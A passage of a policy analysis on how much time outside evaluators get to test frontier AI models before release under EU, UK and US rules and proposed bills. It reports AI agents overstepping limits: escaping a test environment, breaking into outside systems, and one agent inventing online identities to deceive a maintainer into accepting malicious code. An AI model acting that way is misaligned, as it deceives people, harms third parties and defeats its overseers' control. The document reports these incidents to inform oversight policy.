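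Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. Article 55 still applies to all four companies if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

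Neither Meta nor xAI singled out testing time in its objections. The Frontier Model Forum came closer to doing so when it argued that the timing of outside tests should depend on a model's risk. Appendix 3.4 already allows for that, which may be one reason the 20-business-day figure caused so little public dispute.

### Practice and enforcement since August 2025

Between September 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, both signatories of the Code, released at least five models that an outside evaluator had ten business days or fewer to test. These were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5. GPT-5, which came out five days after the Act's duties began to apply, is the only model on public record that came close to the Code's 20 business days.

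A short window does not prove that a developer broke its commitments. Its own teams may have had 20 days, and other external evaluators may have had longer windows that nobody published. OpenAI might also have argued that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was similar enough to GPT-5 to need no outside evaluation. Opus 4.6 is the hardest case to defend, because Apollo Research had no time to develop new tests, and Appendix 3.4 is supposed to allow time for that kind of work.

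All five models came out before the AI Office could enforce the rules. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Dozens of companies received them (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026), and developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered security, monitoring after release and how developers allow independent external testing (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The AI Office may therefore know much more than the public about testing times, but it has not publicly objected to the length of any access window.

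Its public statements have mostly concerned the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had considered the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient.

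Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can act while a model is still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the Act's duties apply from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is a law about products and that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply before a product reaches the market. The disagreement matters less for testing time than for break-ins, because a model released too early is already on the market, and the AI Office can then ask how its developer tested it. But if evaluators complained a week before the release that they needed more time, the AI Office might not be able to make the developer wait.

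The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That would be fewer than three people for each of the 15 developers to be supervised. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has enough legal power but needs more political backing, money and technical expertise.

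Missed incident reports may be an easier place for it to start, because it is much simpler to prove that a report never arrived than that an evaluation should have taken another two weeks. The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Soares reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software repository.

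## Early access for the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

UK AISI, a well-funded government institute, tests models before release because developers let it. The arrangement began as a promise in 2023 and still has no basis in law. Britain also lacks the EU's legal duty to test, its figure of 20 business days and a regulator that can fine developers. The lack of a legal basis became a practical problem in September 2026, when the US government asked two developers to let American agencies test first.

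### What developers promised in 2023

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), each agreed to give his government access to new models before release, the first such promise to any country. Three weeks later Sunak announced that the companies had committed to "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. Officials had negotiated that wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details. Because of the "or", developers could arguably have met the commitment by giving priority access to a model already on sale.

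The government then asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers in a trained model, which are a developer's most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request when they realized they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface while the model stayed on the developer's computers. But a developer that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed to keep classified information out of their prompts. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, testers ask it for the same kind of laboratory advice about a harmless one.

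The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the written record from the Bletchley Park summit that November. It is a chair's statement that names ten countries, the EU and the leading Western developers, and says the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. It doesn't commit any company to handing over a model, and it sets no testing period and no procedure for responding to a worrying result. It gives the main role in external testing to the governments of countries that develop the models, which for most frontier models means the United States. Those governments would share results with countries where the model will be deployed, if they could do so safely. The deploying countries keep their own responsibilities, but the statement gives Britain no particular right to test an American model.

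Ministers made the agreement sound much firmer. The UK government (2023) announced a "ground-breaking plan", and Sunak told reporters that the companies had granted Britain "privileged access". Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the government had secured a "landmark agreement" on pre-deployment testing and planned no AI bill that session. The technology news site UKTN (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

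### The first year of testing

In 2024 Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the institute test them first. Anthropic had also released models that March without giving the institute early access. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to go through separate procedures in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. The British institute wrote around that time that it had seen "real engagement" from leading companies and would share more later.

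Critics accused the developers of breaking their word. Meta has a good defence, since the Bletchley statement did not commit it to anything as specific as early access. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to excuse, because their chief executives had agreed to early access in person the year before, even if the published wording was loose.

Access improved, and by November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). At least three were frontier models tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute wanted to work with more companies and expected legislation to make that easier.

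The later agreements are with individual developers. On 8 July 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the institute was getting early access to the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in that month, the think tank CEPA reported that the institute had recently reached agreements with those three developers and Microsoft. Neither list includes Meta or xAI, which also took part at Bletchley. There is no public sign that any of the agreements guarantees a minimum number of days.

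### Testing without a fixed window

The developer controls how long the institute has to test a model, because it decides when the institute and customers each receive it. A developer in a hurry can shorten this testing window without breaking any promise. The recorded windows for recent Claude models were at best barely long enough for the institute's quickest tier of tests, so any slower follow-up tests will probably have to wait until after release.

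AISI partly makes up for limited testing time by preparing in advance. It regularly runs its automated tests on public models so that it can compare a new model's scores with theirs. It also concentrates on models that it expects to match or beat the best available, judging partly by how much computing power was used to train them. It continues testing after release.

The institute can tell a developer which attacks got past its safeguards so that engineers can fix them, and it can warn the rest of the government. It can also publish its results, but TIME found in early 2025 that the institute often did not disclose them, or whether a company had acted on them, for reasons of security and intellectual property. The institute cannot delay a release, even if it finds a serious danger.

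A developer that ignored such a warning would take some risk, because the government would know about the warning. But the institute also has reasons to avoid a quarrel with developers. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

Irving also said that evaluation science is too weak to rule out every risk, and that some experiments that would give more confidence can probably only be done inside the companies. The institute can therefore report dangers it has found but does not certify a model as safe. A power to block releases would be much harder to use when testers had run out of time than when they had found something specific.

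One of the institute's most serious findings came from testing a model that had already been released. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 it ran 122 cybersecurity tests on AI agents, and in 10 of them the agent took unauthorized actions, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real open-source project, inventing online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is.

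The institute published its report on 4 August. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Eleven weeks after the institute's report, Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Published findings can therefore influence a developer even without legal force, though these came too late to affect the release of Mythos 5.

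### The American request to test first

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. But Politico's 2024 report suggests the institute also did not test the Claude models released in March 2024 before their release, so this was probably the first exclusion since early access became routine.

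Only approved organizations could use Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic released the same model for general use, with stricter safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1. The institute could presumably have tested Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the safeguards would have blocked much of its work on biology and hacking. METR did get access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before release (METR, 2026). Its assessment covered the model's ability to do AI research and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, so it was no substitute for the institute's tests.

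On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

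That is a sensible reason to delay wide distribution of a model that is good at finding software flaws. It is a less convincing reason to delay access for a small team of testers in an allied government who are looking for the same dangers. The order of testing also matters, even when nobody refuses access outright. If a developer allows two weeks between having a testable model and releasing it, and CAISI takes one of them, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6, the British institute gets a week at most. American agencies also have a 30-day window under an executive order, which could use up all the time before a release.

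Anthropic appears to have complied. It declined to comment to Politico, but said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that only US organizations had access and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners "as quickly as possible". OpenAI also declined to comment, and it is unclear whether the company withheld anything because of the request. Reports differ on which models were involved. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three models launched on 22 September, while Stan named only Mythos 5.1.

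| Model | Release in 2026 | The institute's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly none before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Test results published on 1 December |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Tested a pre-release version |

The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Early access has since resumed for at least one of the two companies. The institute's December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Its test results for GPT-6.2 Astra appeared about two weeks after that model's release, so they do not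 show when OpenAI gave the institute access.

### Whether Britain will legislate

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years into government, it had not introduced them. Narayan defended the voluntary system in July 2026 but did not rule out a law.

Parliament has pressed harder. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published on 14 September 2026, called for new legislation covering the whole life of an AI system and a single regulator able to enforce it. The committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers, and the government had two months to respond, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has also introduced a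 private member's bill against "superintelligent" AI, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, came closer to the problem of testing time. In October it questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the committee published in November, identifies ten gaps in British protection, including no legal powers to get access to models, no safety evidence before release, and no power to stop.

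A right of access would let the institute demand a model like Mythos 5.1, and it would have given Anthropic a legal duty to weigh against an American request. But unless the institute could also stop a release, a developer could give it three days and then release the model whatever it found. To protect testing time, the law would also need to set a minimum number of days or keep the model off the British market until the institute has finished. It would also have to define what the institute tests, since an agent with internet access and passwords can do things that the underlying model cannot do alone.

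*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported in October that the British government was preparing to call for international regulation. At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, December 2026). An argument for this order is that most frontier developers are American, and one that disliked a British law could delay releasing its models in Britain or withhold them. But the Bletchley statement was also a set of international principles, and Anthropic did not breach them by releasing Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

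## The American executive order and its 30-day window

The British institute's time with a new model depends partly on how long American agencies want it first. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the federal government their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the order sets no minimum period.

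### The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected companies and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that UK AISI found the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington, but conceded that "there was some truth to it" (The Journal).

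The administration had previously taken a hard line against AI safety rules. By early May it was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The White House was also weighing a formal government role in vetting all new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported, citing the New York Times, that some officials wanted the government to see models first without the power to block them. The order Trump signed a month later is close to what those officials wanted.

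In May CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so five leading American developers had agreed to let it test their models before release. None of the agreements is known to guarantee a set number of days for testing.

### The abandoned 90-day draft

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned him beforehand (The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft had a 90-day review window.

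Sources disagree on whether the 90-day review would have been compulsory. The Next Web calls it mandatory, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that the draft would have invited companies to give early access voluntarily, as does EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The review in the draft Trump declined to sign was almost certainly voluntary, though a tougher version may have circulated earlier. Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, the day after the cancelled ceremony, and an editor's note to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the signed text as "nearly identical" to it. Changing 90 days to 30 would fit that description, but making a compulsory review optional would not.

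If so, the industry was objecting mainly to the length of the window. EDUCAUSE reported that industry representatives argued 90 days would slow releases. They had a point, because at the pace of Anthropic's recent Opus releases, a developer that used the full 90 days would have had a second model ready before the government finished with the first. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked for 14 days instead. That figure is doubtful, since the same article calls the draft mandatory and does not identify the news reports it relies on.

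### What the order provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The test has a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it early.

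The order allows government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before developers plan to release a covered model to "other trusted partners". This sets a maximum but no minimum. If a developer plans to give its model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, the order allows it to give the agencies access on 1 September, for the full 30 days, to wait until 28 September, which leaves them three days, or to give them no access at all.

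The American order asks for at most 30 calendar days, or 20 to 22 business days. That is about the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

The developer can release the model when the 30 days end, whatever the agencies have found. The order doesn't require the agencies to finish their tests or write a report, and they share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

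The window ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be weeks before the public does. Partners can use those weeks to look for and repair flaws in their own systems. This fits the order's purpose, which is mostly to prepare defenders. Another section of the order set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. A month may be enough for agencies to find some of the holes in their own networks, but it is less likely to be enough to establish whether a model would deceive the people supervising it. The order does not call for testing that.

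The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order doesn't define "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner. If an outside evaluator such as METR or UK AISI also counts as one, the order puts it behind the American agencies in the queue. In September, the White House asked developers to put UK AISI in that same position.

The threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would fall outside the order as written. Because the threshold is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model exceeds it.

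The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a requirement for a licence or clearance before a model's release. That statement does not affect the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

### An unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials presented it to a small group of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry,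 also lists Microsoft among the companies that know the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had given feedback on a draft (Semafor).

Public knowledge of the contents comes from people who attended or were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The last two conditions have no clear definition. These criteria are looser than the order, which promised a measured threshold for hacking ability. One source later told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), 9 September).

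Officials from several agencies share the review, so no single office is responsible for finishing it. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, who often use a new model in their work long before customers get it. If that is right, the framework covers the risk of harm inside the company, which rules about release dates miss. But it would also give developers a strong reason to offer ten days instead of 30, because they could not use their best model for their own research while the government tests it.

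Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This reduces the problem with early checkpoints, but the agencies then start testing late, when a developer has already planned its launch and any fix is likely to delay it.

Smaller developers objected that they had to compete under rules they could not read. People in the industry told Semafor that firms that had not been briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The framework excludes open models, and some companies that publish their models' weights told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework's text published.

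The exclusion also helps open developers, since a company trying to catch up can release a model without waiting. This is the more serious problem for testing time. The leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish the weights of many of their models. If an American company waits 30 days and a Chinese rival doesn't, the American company is in the same position as the covered developer in the earlier example, which ended up worse off than it would have been with no law.

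The government has still not published the framework, and the full text does not appear to have leaked. Companies sent back edits to a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version in August, so the companies have been working largely from memory. On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the text (Protect Democracy (2026), *Complaint*). The White House science office then released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

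### How long agencies had the models

Neither the government nor the developers have published start and end dates for any review under the order. For some models, other dates give a rough idea of when the review took place.

| Model | Government's time before release | What happened around release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not public | Export controls from 12 to 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Previews for about a month, length of hands-on testing not public | About 20 approved companies from 26 June, general release set for 9 July |
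| GPT-6 Astra | Not public, probably 30 days at most under the final framework | General release on 3 September |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Not public | General release in September and November |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June after previewing it with the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). During that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings with the White House, and OpenAI wrote only that it had previewed its "plans and the models' capabilities". Agencies may therefore have spent much less than a month testing the model themselves.

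CAISI then did further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), 8 July). If the further tests began with the limited release, they lasted 11 days at most. They may have been useful, since Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Fortune's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S. officials* (2026)).

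A White House official denied that the government had approved anything and told Axios that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But Altman had told his staff in a memo that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (The Information). He wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", though he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (teiss).

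Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra. He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it" (Axios), and called it a "productive process" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). OpenAI released Astra exactly 30 days after the White House meeting on the framework, which left just enough time for the agencies to have had the full window but doesn't show that they did. OpenAI was also holding the model back for its own reasons. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Astra might not have come out sooner even if the government had needed only a week.

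On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led the company to suspend access to both models worldwide within 90 minutes. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used that authority to control access to an AI model. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 before the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The 18-day interruption came after the models' release, so it gave testers no protected time before deployment.

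### The Biden order's reporting rule

The previous federal policy, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, was compulsory but had different requirements. Companies developing the most powerful models had to report regularly to the Commerce Department, and their reports had to include the results of red-team tests and the measures protecting the models' weights. Until the department set its own threshold, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (Mondaq).

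| | Biden order, 2023 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | None |
| What the government receives | Test results and security measures | Access to the model, if offered |
| Which models | Those above a published computing threshold | Those above a classified hacking threshold |
| Time for testing | No minimum or maximum | Up to 30 days |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

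The Biden rule did not protect testing time either. A developer could test for three days, report the results and release the model. But the government would at least have received results for every model above the threshold, whether or not the developer would have volunteered them. The 2026 order lets officials run their own tests, which are better evidence than a developer's summary, but only on models that developers choose to hand over.

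The Biden rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Ball and Frazier doubt that the law could support compulsory testing. One part of the law lets the government put its own orders first, another lets it offer loans and grants, and a third lets it collect information from companies, mainly to find weak points in supply chains. They think none of these clearly covers an order to hand over a model, although the third comes closest to supporting the Biden rule on reports.

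### The case for a voluntary window

On 5 May, before the 90-day draft became public, Ball and Frazier published a proposal for CAISI to test models with substantially new abilities for two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious threat, it would tell the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which could draw on an existing emergency fund to help towns, hospitals and companies repair their systems. The scheme would need no new law, and courts would have little to strike down.

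Ball and Frazier argue that developers would agree to testing because they fear the consequences of refusing. A company that refused testing and then saw criminals use its model would face public anger and probably stricter rules. Ball and Frazier also imagine a developer releasing a strong hacking model a few days before an election, after which the losing candidates blame the model for the result. A short government test before release would make such accusations harder to sustain.

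Participation so far supports the case for a voluntary scheme, at least for the largest companies. OpenAI submitted Astra although it did not have to, and the main developers agreed to the framework. The scheme was also quick to set up, when Congress had passed no law on the subject. A fixed maximum is also valuable to developers. In June OpenAI had no firm date for the end of its limited release, and wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default". With a 30-day limit, it would have known when it could expect to launch.

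But Ball and Frazier describe an incentive to take part, which a developer can do for only five days. The public would learn that the government had tested the model, but not for how long. A developer therefore gets most of the reputational benefit from the first few days, while the burden on it grows with each further day. Developers would have more reason to offer a long window if the government published the length of each review.

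A day after Trump signed the order, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule that would legally require the most capable models to "undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release" but would not give regulators the power to block them (Longform). A company that already submits its models loses little from such a rule, and gains if its rivals have to do the same.

### The critics and a proposed repair

Critics from different political camps argue that the scheme is not really voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, quoted by Nolan, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". They have good evidence from June, when one developer lost its market within 90 minutes and another let officials approve its customers.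 But both happened before the framework existed, and the government has not publicly blocked a release since.

The scheme may work because of the threat behind it. In the example of the two developers, each gains 3 by cutting its testing, whatever its rival does. Suppose a developer would lose 5, the value of a three-week lead in that example, from a shutdown of nearly three weeks like Anthropic's. A developer that thought skipping the review was more than 60% likely to cause such a shutdown would do better to take part. But a threat like this is an unreliable way to protect testing time, because a company cannot tell whether two weeks of access would satisfy officials or whether they would treat a rival the same way.

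Protect Democracy argues that because the rules are secret, Congress cannot oversee them and outsiders cannot tell whether favouritism affects who gets access. Independent evaluators also don't know what the government tests for, so they may repeat its work or skip tests they wrongly assume it has run. The administration has a fair reason to keep its hacking benchmark classified, since a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. That does not justify withholding the length of the review or the names of the agencies involved, and Protect Democracy has not asked for the classified material.

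There is also disagreement about who should do the testing. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and gives the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, a consulting role. The White House also issued a directive in June reining in CAISI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. CAISI nonetheless tested GPT-5.6 that summer. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, told Nolan that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

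*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, offers the most detailed proposal for fixing the order. Liu's main objection is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and people with experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Unlike some private evaluators, they also don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

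Under the second part of the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organization does. A power company could then find out whether it qualified, and a developer could see why the government had approved some customers and not others. The criteria might also settle whether independent evaluators can get models early.

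Both changes would make the reviews more credible, but neither would make them longer. Liu accepts that another assessor adds time, but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have contracts and staff. Under a 30-day maximum, though, any time spent handing the model to a second team leaves less time for testing. The centres could avoid some of this loss by checking the benchmark between releases. They would still need enough days to run it on each new model, and under the order the developer decides how many days they get.

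## Proposals to make a testing window compulsory in the United States

Executive Order 14409 lets developers decide how much testing time to give the government, from none to the full 30 days. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants to set a minimum by law. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would require developers to provide access to frontier models at least 45 days before release.

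### Warner's 45 days and Cruz's objection

Forty-five calendar days contain 31 to 33 business days, compared with the EU's 20. The extra time is mostly useful for fixing problems the evaluator finds. If an evaluator took 20 business days, the developer would have at least 11 left to respond to its findings, whereas OpenAI had three after receiving METR's preliminary results on GPT-5.

The bill would also create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and require companies to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases. If this requirement covers accidents during testing, a report made at the 30-day deadline could come too late to affect a release. A company that took the full 30 days to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would tell the government before release only if the break-in happened in the first 15 days of the testing window.

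Warner and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the bill on 24 September 2026. Schatz argued that Congress should act before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," he told reporters that day (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

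On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz was negotiating his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. That same morning, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled. Cruz told them he wanted to move forward but that "we don’t yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", so his committee could not take it up until after the November election. Passing Warner's bill by unanimous consent would have bypassed both the committee and the talks.

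One senator can stop a bill this way, so the objection is poor evidence of how the full Senate would vote on a compulsory window. Warner said he would keep pushing, but he expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November.

### Enforcement in Warner's July bill

Warner had introduced another compulsory window two months earlier, in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The bill would give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before the model enters "interstate or foreign commerce". That is 15 business days, about when, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, testing starts to go beyond obvious weaknesses. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, contrasts this duty with the voluntary scheme in the executive order. Axios' *Inside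 Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described the bill as part of a wider package, which Warner made a theme of his re-election campaign.

The July bill sets much stricter requirements for access than for time. Developers would have to hand over the model's weights and any software needed to run it. British officials asked for weights in 2023 and dropped the request when the companies refused. With the weights, the NSA could run as many tests as its computers allow, fine-tune the model and examine its internals, without the developer watching. But each extra copy would give foreign intelligence services another chance to steal the model. The bill would add to that risk by opening a secure "test-bed" to other federal agencies, independent experts and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Those operators could check before release whether a model threatens their own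 systems, but only within the same 21 days.

A model would count as a frontier model if it "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition includes biology, which the executive order's threshold leaves out, and does not exempt small companies. It is also vague. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop tests to decide which abilities count, but the bill sets no deadline for them, and its section on access does not postpone developers' duty until the tests exist. Until then, a developer might have to guess whether its model qualified.

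The bill would reserve 21 days for testing, after which the developer could release the model regardless of what the NSA found. The NSA would share guidance on security threats, but the developer would not have to follow it.

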